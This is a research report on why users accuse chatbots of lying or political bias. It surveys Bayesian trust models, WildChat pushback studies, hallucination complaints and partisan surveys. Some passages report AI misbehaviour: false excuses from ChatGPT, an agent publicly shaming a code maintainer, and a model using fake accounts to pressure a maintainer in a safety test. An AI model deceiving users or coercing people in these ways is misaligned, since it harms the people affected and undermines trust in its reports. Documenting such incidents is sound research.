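This person trusts the right-leaning source more than the neutral one, although the right-leaning source is less accurate. A small bias has such a large effect because the person's reasoning is so noisy that it would correlate at only 0.2 even with a perfect source. The person's reasoning correlates at 0.12 with the neutral source and 0.14 with the right-leaning one. The person divides both figures by 0.2, so a difference of 0.02 in correlation becomes a difference of 0.10 in trust.

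The person trusts the neutral source as much as it deserves but thinks it leans left. The person's own conclusions tend to favor the right. Because those conclusions seem unbiased to the person, they infer that the truth tends to favor the right too, so a source without that tendency appears to lean left. A liberal with a bias of −0.1 would see the same source as leaning equally far to the right. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, biased people on both sides see any informative, unbiased source as biased against them. Two users could therefore accuse the same neutral chatbot of opposite slants, even after each had used it for years.

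Trust in the neutral source can also fall. Gentzkow and colleagues extended the theory to people who are unsure how accurate their own reasoning is. Such people often become overconfident, because the only way they can explain why their conclusions agree so closely with like-minded sources is to assume their own reasoning is more accurate. In an extreme case, where their reasoning contains almost no information but some bias, they can end up barely trusting a perfectly accurate source.

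Gentzkow and colleagues defend the assumption that people are sure they are unbiased by arguing that people who trusted nothing to be unbiased could never learn which sources to believe. The standard people trust could be their own reasoning, or what their mother, the Bible or scientists say. The results also hold if people admit to a small bias. The theory does not cover readers who accept that they might have a large bias, or who regularly find out the true answers.

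People who underestimate how biased everyone's reasoning is, including their own, may come to mistrust the other side's motives. Someone who assumes that honest reasoning has no political tilt would conclude that a source that seems tilted is being deliberately dishonest.

The two theories disagree about whether competition helps. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that independent rivals reduce distortion because they expose one another's false reports. They found that television coverage of Bush and Gore before the 2000 election was more even-handed in more competitive markets. Gentzkow and colleagues conclude that competition can increase disagreement, since some outlets will choose the slant that a biased audience trusts most. Seeing several sources doesn't necessarily help. The theories differ largely because rivals reveal the truth in the earlier one, while nobody ever learns it in the later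 one. A wider choice of chatbots might therefore make users better informed about questions they can check, such as tomorrow's weather, and more divided about questions they can't.

### Distrusting unwelcome news

In both theories, people want to know the truth. The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence partly by whether they want its conclusion to be true.

Much of the evidence fits either bias or Bayesian reasoning. In a 1979 experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their existing views. Psychologists often cite it as proof of confirmation bias, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that Bayes' rule predicts the same result. They also cite a survey in which nearly 30% of conservatives and under 15% of liberals said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National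 Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. Conservatives may distrust public radio because they dislike its reports or because those reports conflict with what they believe.

To separate the explanations, a researcher needs news that people might like or dislike but that gives a Bayesian no evidence about whether its source is truthful. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) used the median of each participant's beliefs, the figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Participants then received a message that this figure was too high or too low, and judged whether its source was truthful.

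For example, suppose someone's median for the change in violent crime is a rise of 4%. By their estimate, a source that is right 90% of the time would say "higher than 4%" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 for a source that is always right, one that is always wrong and one that flips a coin. Since the message is equally likely from all of them, it does not change a Bayesian's trust in the source. Bayes' rule does not explain why a person would find "higher" more believable than "lower" because it suits their party.

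Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on seven topics: immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. He concluded that such reasoning helps explain polarization and overconfidence. His result is stronger evidence of motives than the death penalty experiment or the survey about Fox News, because a difference in prior beliefs can't produce it. But it depends on people reporting their medians accurately. It also doesn't show how much of the distrust in everyday disagreements comes from motives, because the design removes the part that Bayes' rule would explain.

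The explanations can also combine. Gentzkow and colleagues list motivated reasoning as a possible cause of the small biases in their theory. A person's wishes might slightly bias their reasoning, and years of otherwise sensible inference could turn that bias into deep distrust of a neutral source.

### Telling the explanations apart with a chatbot

A user's distrust should depend on how sure they were if they follow Bayes' rule, and on what they hoped to hear if they engage in motivated reasoning. People tend to believe what suits their side, so the two explanations usually predict the same distrust. The most informative users are those whose beliefs differ from what they hoped to hear.

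The claim that violent crime fell in 2025, during a Republican presidency, could help separate the effect of prior beliefs on trust from the effect of political motives. Just over half of Republicans told Gallup in October 2025 that crime had risen over the past year. A chatbot that says violent crime fell would contradict a Republican who believes it rose, but the answer would be good news for their party. A Democrat who already believes that it fell would see their belief confirmed but find the answer politically unwelcome. If people adjust their trust only by Bayes' rule, the Republican should trust the chatbot less afterward and the Democrat should trust it more. If political motives dominate, the opposite should happen. A researcher would need to record both what people believe and what they hope is true before the chatbot answers, since some Republicans may want to be proved right about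 crime more than they want good news for their party.

Another test would compare political claims with neutral ones that users hold just as firmly, such as a mistaken belief about which of two cities is larger. A Bayesian who thinks the source equally competent on both subjects, and doesn't particularly suspect it of political slant, would lose the same amount of trust in either case. Motivated reasoning predicts a larger loss on the political claim. But if users suspect slant, Bayes' rule also predicts a larger loss on the political claim, so the researcher would have to measure that suspicion first.

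Proof that the chatbot was right should also help test this explanation. If user A learned for certain, after the first denial, that crime had fallen, A's trust should rise from 0.39 to 0.76 under Bayes' rule, which is higher than before the argument began. If a user accepted the proof but still trusted the chatbot less than at the start, Bayes' rule would be hard-pressed to explain it. A user who rejected the proof would be harder to interpret, because they might distrust whoever supplied it.

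Researchers could also adapt Thaler's design by having a chatbot tell people that their medians are too high or too low, but the results would be harder to interpret if users suspected the chatbot of favoring one party. Suppose a user starts with the probabilities in the worked example, except that a slanted chatbot would always say "lower" on crime. Hearing "lower" would then raise the user's probability that the chatbot is slanted from 0.10 to 0.18 by Bayes' rule, without any wishful thinking. To rule this out, participants would have to know that the possible sources differ only in accuracy, which is easier to arrange for an unnamed source in an experiment than for a chatbot with a political reputation.

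## What users object to in real conversations

No published study appears to have measured what share of "you lied" accusations against chatbots are really disagreements. A researcher would need a large set of accusations, the answers that provoked them, the facts, and some record of what the model represented as true when it answered. Conversation logs contain the first two, and a researcher can often look up the facts. But the logs show only what the model said, so a researcher can't use them to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

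The available studies count categories broader than perceived dishonesty. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) is about hostility toward 25 deployed models, and a hostile user may not be accusing the model of anything. Other researchers have counted doubts, corrections and bad reviews, and one of them also estimated how often the chatbot was right when users objected.

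### Pushback after a contradiction

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined what people wrote next after ChatGPT either challenged a position they had stated as their own (an uncongenial answer) or endorsed one (a congenial answer). Huang searched for these exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of logs from people who used ChatGPT for free in exchange for sharing what they wrote. The conversations dated from April 2023 to July 2025.

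A text-ranking program proposed possible challenges and endorsements, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the actual ones without access to the user's reaction. GPT-6.1 Sol then classified whether each user's next message was pushback, counting even "are you sure?".

When users replied, they pushed back after 20.5% of 855 challenges and 8.2% of 922 endorsements. Pushback was thus two and a half times as common after challenges, though about four in five users who replied to a challenge did not push back. The judge found that users acknowledged the assistant's point in only 2.1% of replies to challenges and 5.5% of replies to endorsements. When Huang counted users who left without replying as not pushing back, in a random subset of 300 conversations, the pushback rates were 14.0% after challenges and 6.7% after endorsements.

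A language model also rated whether the assistant's position was correct. Users pushed back after 19.3% of the challenges rated correct and 23.8% of those rated incorrect. For endorsements, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. Pushback therefore depended more on whether the assistant agreed with the user, a difference of about 12 points, than on whether its position was rated correct, a difference of about 5. The smaller difference is uncertain for challenges because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (16.2% to 22.5% and 17.8% to 29.7%).

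When Claude Opus 5.5 rated 150 of the challenges, the gap was wider, with users objecting to 13.8% of correct challenges (11 of 80) and 26.6% of incorrect ones (17 of 64). These percentages rest on few cases, and the two raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. "Incorrect" included factual errors, but it often meant that the assistant had objected to something or refused a request without good reason.

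### How many objections are misdirected

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many objections are misdirected, meaning that they are aimed at a challenge that was correct. If *c* is the share of challenges that are correct, the misdirected share of objections is

0.193*c* ÷ (0.193*c* + 0.238(1 − *c*))

Huang's overall rate of 20.5% implies that *c* is about 0.73, given rates of 19.3% for correct challenges and 23.8% for incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 challenges that got a reply, 730 would be correct and draw 141 objections, while the other 270 would draw 64, so about 69% of objections would be misdirected. The table shows this share for other values of *c* and for both sets of labels. Its first row uses the share of correct challenges in the sample that Opus rated.

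| Challenges that are correct | Objections that are misdirected (main labels) | Objections that are misdirected (Opus labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 50% | 39% |
| 73% | 69% | 58% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% |

If users objected regardless of who was right, the misdirected share would equal *c*. A developer therefore learns rather little from an objection. If 73% of challenges are correct, an objection lowers the probability that the assistant was right to 69% by the main labels, or to 58% by the Opus labels, so the assistant would still probably be right.

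The 39% in the first row suggests the opposite, and it is the only figure based directly on counted cases (11 of 28 objections). But 44% of the challenges in that sample were incorrect, and challenges in general may not be wrong that often. If Huang deliberately included many incorrect challenges, 39% would be too low for WildChat as a whole.

These estimates may not apply to typical challenges, because Huang deliberately selected clear, explicit ones by taking the top 0.6% of the ranking. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. The assistant's stance wasn't assigned at random, so challenges and endorsements differ in topic and in how far into the conversation they came. The judge caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public set, and no human labeled the WildChat messages under Huang's own definitions. If the judge missed objections to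 correct and incorrect challenges equally often, the misdirected share would stay the same, but the true rate of pushback would be higher than estimated.

The age of the data also matters, because nearly half of the conversations date from 2023 and the assistants were mostly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A newer model that makes fewer factual errors would have a higher *c*, so a larger share of the objections to it would be misdirected.

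Most importantly, pushback is not the same as an accusation of lying, and most people who write "are you sure?" aren't accusing anyone. Accusations could be misdirected more often than objections in general, if they come from the people with the firmest beliefs. They could also be misdirected less often, because some people accuse a chatbot only after looking something up or catching it in a contradiction. Huang's figures don't show which effect is stronger, but they do show that assistant error is a poor explanation for most objections to a contradiction. Even a wrong answer is a lie only if it falls in the "dishonest and wrong" row of the grid of cases.

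### Simulated users object for different reasons

Huang mainly wanted to find out whether language models can stand in for people in tests of this kind, as they do in many tests of sycophancy. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna read the same conversations and wrote the user's next message. It pushed back after 27.1% of the assistant's challenges and the same share of its endorsements.

Whether the assistant was right did make a difference. The simulator pushed back after 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones. In one conversation, a user argued that a distant observer would never see anything enter a black hole, since the fall would appear to last forever and the hole would evaporate first. The assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing the user, explained why the argument was mistaken.

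If 73% of challenges were correct, about 54% of this simulator's objections would be aimed at correct challenges, compared with 69% for real users. A developer who relied on it would overestimate how informative users' objections are. When Huang instructed the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew, the share of incorrect challenges it disputed fell only from 53.7% to 52.0%. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement about as much as real users did, but they pushed back after 50.0% and 43.4% of challenges, respectively, compared with about 21% for the real users in those conversations.

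### Doubts, corrections and requests for evidence

People question chatbots about many things besides their own beliefs. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 98,007 English conversations from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of chats that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They counted 368,644 exchanges in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. The user checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges.

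Biswas and Lin give the example of a chatbot that cites an official notice and says applications close on Friday. They distinguish a user who checks the answer by asking where the notice says that from one who challenges it by replying that the notice says Monday. Only the second user disputes the answer, and neither calls it a lie. Biswas and Lin note that a transcript doesn't establish whether the user was right.

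The 28.7% figure is higher than Huang's 20.5%, even though most of these chatbot answers presumably didn't contradict anyone. The definitions account for some of the difference. Checking includes asking what a claim is based on, and challenging includes proposing an alternative, so a programmer who asks why a fix should work could count. A language model assigned the labels here too. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in samples of 200 each, but nobody has estimated how many cases it missed.

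Much of the doubt is concentrated in a few conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. Conversations like this were most common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%), and least common when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). Users who challenged one answer were 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge the next than users who had accepted one. Most of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, which suggests that some conversations are contentious throughout and that one dispute only slightly raises the chance of another. A developer who counts complaints by message will therefore mostly be counting complaints from a few users or about a few subjects.

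User A in the earlier worked example lost trust over a series of contradictions. Such a series might look like one of these contentious conversations, but so would an afternoon of failed attempts to fix a printer, and a reader can't distinguish the two from the counts.

The chatbots cited research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the exchanges, but gave a web address in only 1.33%. The program that detected appeals to authority was often mistaken, and correcting for its errors lowers the ratio of appeals to web addresses from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. When an answer includes "according to the FBI" but no link, a doubtful user can do little except trust the chatbot or argue with it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of the news, a source has less reason to distort when its audience can find out the truth, so missing links matter for honesty as well as for trust.

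Users were about 1.9 times as likely to challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, when it contained a web address. Perhaps chatbots give links on subjects that people would dispute anyway. Challenges were almost equally likely whether or not an answer expressed uncertainty (a ratio of 1.04), although in technical conversations they were slightly less likely when it did (0.86). None of this comes from an experiment, so it can't show that adding a link or a word like "probably" changes how people react.

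### Why complaints are hard to learn from

Developers would like to train models on users' objections, so it matters to them how many are misdirected. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked at WildChat and at LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models. They divided negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer was wrong, saying so and correcting it, and asking for missing information. There is no separate category for accusations of dishonesty, so if users accuse a chatbot of lying, the accusation is counted as the second or third kind.

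Liu and colleagues reviewed 108 conversations by hand and found that feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later stages of long conversations. Positive feedback was rare. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier collection of feedback, so they contained more of it than usual. Refusals are unlikely to explain the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of responses and were about equally common before praise and before complaints. Biswas and Lin found that refusals roughly doubled the likelihood of a challenge relative to acceptance, but refusals appeared in only 2,159 of their exchanges, too few to explain a large share of the challenges.

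Praise was also a doubtful guide. Messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users thanking the model for going along with requests it should have refused. A model can therefore win approval by giving in to such requests, just as a sycophantic model can by agreeing with a false belief.

Training on the complaints had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the rewritten answers. On a set of short questions, using the complaint helped both smaller models when the conversations came from WildChat, but only one when they came from LMSYS. On longer and harder questions, both models did worse when trained on answers rewritten using the complaint than on answers written from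 scratch.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the complaints are useful and the tests are flawed. They inserted errors into good answers, such as deleting a crucial detail or swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve them. A small model fixed 77.9% of the errors when it got feedback explaining the problem and 42.7% when it didn't. A larger model fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. Yet when a language model compared a corrected answer with one that still contained the error, it often preferred the one with the error.

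That result holds for errors the researchers had planted, where the feedback was right by design. Their test on real complaints is harder to interpret because it counted a case as "resolved" if the model did what the feedback asked. With the user's feedback, the larger model resolved 89% of cases, up from 70%. If a user insisted that violent crime rose in 2025 and the model revised its answer to agree, the revision could count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that addressing real feedback doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Human reviewers also agreed only weakly with the model that scored these cases (a kappa of 0.24).

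They also tried to remove complaints that reflected personal taste, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. A language model judged that only 47.9% of real complaints contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. This is the closest thing to a count of complaints that aren't about errors, but it concerns preferences more than beliefs. A complaint based on a false belief, such as that crime had risen, could easily pass the filter, because if the belief were true, every user should hear about it.

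The two sides agree more than they seem to. Feedback helps when it points to an actual error, but in real conversations only some of it does. Neither study separates users who caught a model's mistake from users who were wrong themselves.

### What people mean when they say a chatbot lies

*My AI is Lying to Me*, by Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, is mostly about errors, although its title quotes an accusation of dishonesty. The researchers began with three million reviews of 90 mobile apps that use AI, written between 2022 and 2024. They narrowed these to about 20,000 by searching for keywords related to false statements, nonsense and inventions, and for expressions of distrust such as "bot is lying". A scoring program then picked the 1,000 most promising reviews for two researchers to read. They confirmed that 350 reported what the industry calls a hallucination, a plausible but false or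 meaningless output.

Of those 350 reports, 38% concerned factual errors, 25% nonsense or irrelevant answers, and 15% invented information. One reviewer's travel guide called Paris the capital of England. Another's recipe app invented a spice. Reports in the remaining categories included an assistant that contradicted itself and pictures of people with three hands. When a program grouped the reviews by vocabulary, "lie" fell into the same group as "made up", "invented" and "fabricated". A typical reviewer in this group suspected that the AI had made up a story because they couldn't find it anywhere. The most frequent words of complaint were "wrong", "incorrect" and "false".

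These reviewers seem to have used "lying" mainly when a model made something up. That is understandable, because a person who described in detail something that doesn't exist would usually be lying. When a language model does this, it is more often an error, produced in the same way as its correct answers.

The study gives no usable estimate of how common such reports are. Its figure of 1.75% comes from dividing the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 filtered reviews, although the researchers read only 1,000 of them. The rate among those 1,000 was 35%, but they were the reviews most likely to qualify. Massenon and colleagues also had only the reviews, not the conversations behind them. If a reviewer was wrong about a fact and blamed the app, the review would have counted as a report of a factual error, so the study couldn't have identified such cases even if they were common.

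People who judge someone else's conversation also tend to see error where they might suspect a human speaker of lying. In a scenario from *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a chatbot helping to plan a vacation makes increasingly fantastical suggestions. Of 28 participants, 15 called this bad behavior, most often because it was untrue, and they attributed it to unintentional hallucination. A few objected more to how the chatbot reacted when the user questioned it, and one thought it seemed to be gaslighting the user. Reddit users use similar language in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), which collected their experiences of sycophancy and related problems. Some users therefore complain about a chatbot that agrees too readily, though presumably not while it is agreeing with them.

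A chatbot's response can turn a complaint about an error into an accusation. In the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) closely analyzed WildChat conversations in which users confronted ChatGPT over obvious mistakes. One user noticed that ChatGPT had given the wrong catalog number for an asteroid and asked whether it had hallucinated. ChatGPT denied this and said it had merely made an error, and they argued about the word for several messages.

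Another user tried several download links that didn't work, then asked ChatGPT whether it had made up the websites. It replied that the user had caught it, and apologized for misleading them. The user believed it and told it off. But ChatGPT had no record of why it produced the links, and the user had earlier instructed it to play a boastful character that makes up answers when it doesn't know them. The reply fitted both the character and the question. As Erdal argues, a confession like this is very weak evidence that a model meant to deceive anyone, because chatbots tend to mirror the kind of explanation a user asks for, which makes their denials weak evidence too.

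Excuses can be false as well. When a user complained that links to a laptop maker's support page were broken, ChatGPT suggested that the page might have moved since it last checked, though it had never checked. A user who found this out would have better grounds for suspicion than the broken links alone. Erdal found 24 such conversations by searching for words like "wrong" and for repeated apologies, and kept only those where the chatbot had plainly made a mistake. They illustrate how people talk about errors, but they can't show how many accusations rest on a user's own false belief.

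### Public accusations of each kind

Some users have made their accusations in public, where other people can examine the facts. Famous cases are not evidence of how common each kind of accusation is, but they show how differently the same accusation can turn out.

In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, told a user on X that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and more deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was parroting the "legacy media". He was accusing Grok of error and bias rather than lying. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks killings by extremists, attributed most of those in the preceding decade to the right, which supports Grok's claim about deaths. Which side's violence is more frequent depends more on what one counts. Musk's objection looks like disagreement, at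 least about deaths. Unlike an ordinary user, he could act on it, and he said he was working on the problem.

The next month Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had been asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Some had put Donald Trump last, and Bailey suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. No official statistic can settle a ranking like that, so the answers can't be false in the way a wrong crime rate is. The complaint is about slant, which one ranking can't establish. A fair test would include questions on which an even-handed chatbot would be expected to rank a Democrat last.

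A clearer case of error dates from the early weeks of ChatGPT. Davis (2023), writing for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, confronted the chatbot about a study it had made up. ChatGPT apologized and said that its knowledge ended in 2021, so it had no access to more recent studies. Davis found the apology hollow because a cut-off date can't explain a study that never existed, though it can explain why a model denies a recent event or repeats an outdated figure. The invention was probably an error, but the explanation made the chatbot seem evasive.

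Some public complaints involve real deception. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million X posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting misconduct or alarm and included a picture or a link to a chat. They used one language model to discard clearly irrelevant posts, instructing it to keep borderline ones, which left 183,420. They then used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for clear evidence that an AI system had acted covertly or against its users' intentions. This identified 895 posts describing 698 separate incidents.

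Only about 0.5% of the posts that passed the first screen also passed the second. The rest weren't necessarily false accusations, since many probably accused no one of deception and the second model had instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Not every incident involved a lie. In the highest-scoring one, an AI agent published a blog post shaming the person who had rejected its code for a volunteer project.

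Credible incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screen rose by a factor of only 1.7. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the number in June. These totals include AI systems that ignored instructions or did other harm, as well as those that lied. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic itself described this as "a severe form of dishonesty".

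## What surveys find across party lines

Conversation logs seldom show which party a user supports, so researchers use surveys to learn whether Republicans and Democrats object to the same answers. In the most detailed survey, a 2025 study of perceived slant, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University had 10,007 Americans rate chatbot answers on 30 political topics.

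### Ratings of anonymous answers

Westwood and his colleagues put 30 questions to 24 models from 8 companies, as Harrison describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). When asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, an Alibaba model answered that abolishing it would promote fairness and show that human life is always valuable. Participants saw this answer as left-leaning. They saw a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments for both sides, as neutral.

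Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. They made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that participants said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

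The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model, where a negative score means a perceived tilt toward Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and participants saw it as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and unslanted on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and participants saw it as leaning Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neither way on 21.

If each judgment counts as −1 for a Democratic tilt, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican tilt, a score of −0.17 means that judgments of a Democratic tilt outnumbered judgments of a Republican tilt by 17 in every 100. Different patterns can produce the same average. A model would score zero if nobody saw a slant, but also if every Democrat thought it leaned right and every Republican thought it leaned left. Gentzkow and colleagues' theory predicts the second pattern for a neutral source, so the ratings by party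 are more informative here than the overall scores.

Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-largest perceived slant in both parties' ratings, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

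The researchers also told models to be neutral. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", and participants found them better and less slanted. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

### The later run

Westwood and his colleagues repeated the ratings with the major models available by late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that participants saw every model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. Participants rated xAI's Grok as the most left-slanted, even though Musk often attacks "woke" AI. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats and independents did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models.

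Participants also rated the quality of the answers. Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted toward their own party higher ratings than the other groups did. Yet Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics.

These ratings alone can't show that neutrality made people like an answer. Someone who likes an answer for another reason, such as its clarity, may be less inclined to call it slanted. The test of the neutrality instruction is better evidence because the researchers changed the answers. But the balanced answers may also have been more thorough, and people may have liked the thoroughness instead.

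The ratings also don't rule out that people like sycophancy. The researchers supplied neutrally worded questions, so participants weren't reading replies to opinions they had just expressed. A person can prefer a balanced essay on gun control and still resent a chatbot that rejects their own argument about it.

### How much of the slant is disagreement?

If perceived slant were only disagreement, people would measure an answer's slant by its distance from their own views. Suppose political positions run from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, with a typical Democrat at −4 and a typical Republican at 4. The table shows how each would then see three answers.

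| Position of the answer | As the Democrat sees it | As the Republican sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway between them) | 4 points to the right | 4 points to the left |
| −2 | 2 points to the right | 6 points to the left |
| −6 | 2 points to the left | 10 points to the left |

Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did, which fits all three rows, but Democrats also saw left slant, which fits only the last row. The results therefore contradict the claim that the models are neutral and that partisans see slant only because they disagree with the answers. If people judge slant purely by their own views, most of the models must be to the left of the typical Democrat on these topics. If Democrats can recognize a tilt toward their own side, the answers need only be somewhat left of center. This second reading is plausible because Democrats rated unslanted answers higher.

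Disagreement could still explain much of what individual Democrats reported. Many Democrats support the death penalty or oppose cutting police budgets, and they may account for much of the left slant that Democrats reported on average. A researcher could check by comparing Democrats who agree with an answer to those who don't. If even those who agree see a left slant, disagreement can't be the reason they see it.

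The companies' reputations probably don't explain the ratings, since participants didn't know which model wrote which answer. Even if they assumed that all AI leans left, that would not explain why they rated OpenAI's models so differently from Google's.

A *Washington Post* test of newer models also suggests that participants were responding to something in the text. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), the newspaper asked the models questions from the study, and a reporter recorded whether each answer made left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. OpenAI's model made only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

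The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products that way. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini usually presented both sides within it. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

### Values and facts

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall do not think participants mistook objective facts for political slant. They argue that the study's topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and that Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant on many of them. In Harrison's article, Hall gives the example of the death penalty, where people may accept the same basic facts but disagree about which values matter most.

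This is a good argument about the overall direction of the ratings. If only Republicans had seen a left slant, they might have been reacting to unwelcome facts, but Democrats had less reason to find the same facts unwelcome. The argument explains less well why Republicans saw *more* slant. Topics such as tariffs and gun control involve factual claims as well as values. An answer about tariffs might say that they raise prices, and some of the difference between the parties could come from claims like that.

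The argument also limits how far the study applies to factual contradiction. On the death penalty, a chatbot can present both positions without saying anything false. When a user insists that violent crime rose in 2025, giving equal weight to "it rose" and "it fell" might seem fairer to that user but would misrepresent the evidence. Hall gives an extreme example from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more. Gemini answered that it was up to each individual to decide.

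The perceived slant of a factual answer can also change while the answer stays the same. This may have happened with "crime fell" when the parties' beliefs about crime reversed between 2024 and 2026. Westwood made a related point at a conference in March 2025, where he called political neutrality in technology "a moving target" and presented evidence that perceived slant varies with the user's ideology and the topic (Hoover Institution, 2025).

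Hall told Harrison that the researchers planned to test prompts where the facts are clear. He thought people might see bias in a chatbot's tone alone when it says it will just tell them the facts. Until someone runs such a test, the 2025 ratings are good evidence that chatbots have seemed left-leaning on contested policies, but weak evidence about how people judge a factual correction.

### Trust in AI by party

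Opinion polls measure views of AI in general and don't usually show people an answer to judge. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 1,036 US adults rated their trust in 15 sources of information about the government. AI chatbots were trusted "a great deal" or "quite a bit" by 7%, up from 3% in 2024 but still the lowest share for any source. Another 22% had a moderate amount of trust in them, and 71% had little or none.

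The same AP-NORC poll asked how often various things "are based on factual information". For the results of AI chat programs, 41% answered rarely or never, 43% sometimes and 16% always or often. Ratings for reporting from the media were only slightly better, at 34%, 47% and 18% respectively.

Many of these people had little experience to draw on, since 51% never got information about the government from a chatbot. Other polls also find little political use. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that 57% of adults in a May 2026 Gallup poll said they did not use AI for news at all. Van Green reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) that by October, 8% were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. By comparison, about half of adults use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's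 *Americans and AI* (2026).

*Voters are using AI to fact-check* describes a May 2026 poll with the Rainey Center, a policy organization, in which 59% of voters who used AI for politics trusted the information they got. Trust was much lower among voters who didn't. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already distrust chatbots may avoid them.

The Rainey Center poll also found that about half of voters thought AI tools were biased. Of that half, 40%, or about one voter in five overall, thought the bias was liberal. People who read actual answers seem more likely to perceive a left slant. Many voters may have no opinion about a chatbot's politics until they see it answer a political question.

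YouGov (2026) found in February that 35% of Americans had "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of trust in AI. The share was somewhat higher among Republicans than among Democrats or independents, but it was below half in every party group.

Three other surveys give figures by party. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) asked 2,585 people in June whether they trusted AI to provide "accurate and unbiased" information about politics and current events. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 people in March whether they would be comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 survey that asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The last row of the table gives AP-NORC's figures for the media for comparison.

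| Response | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% | 28% |
| Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | counted with the party they lean toward |
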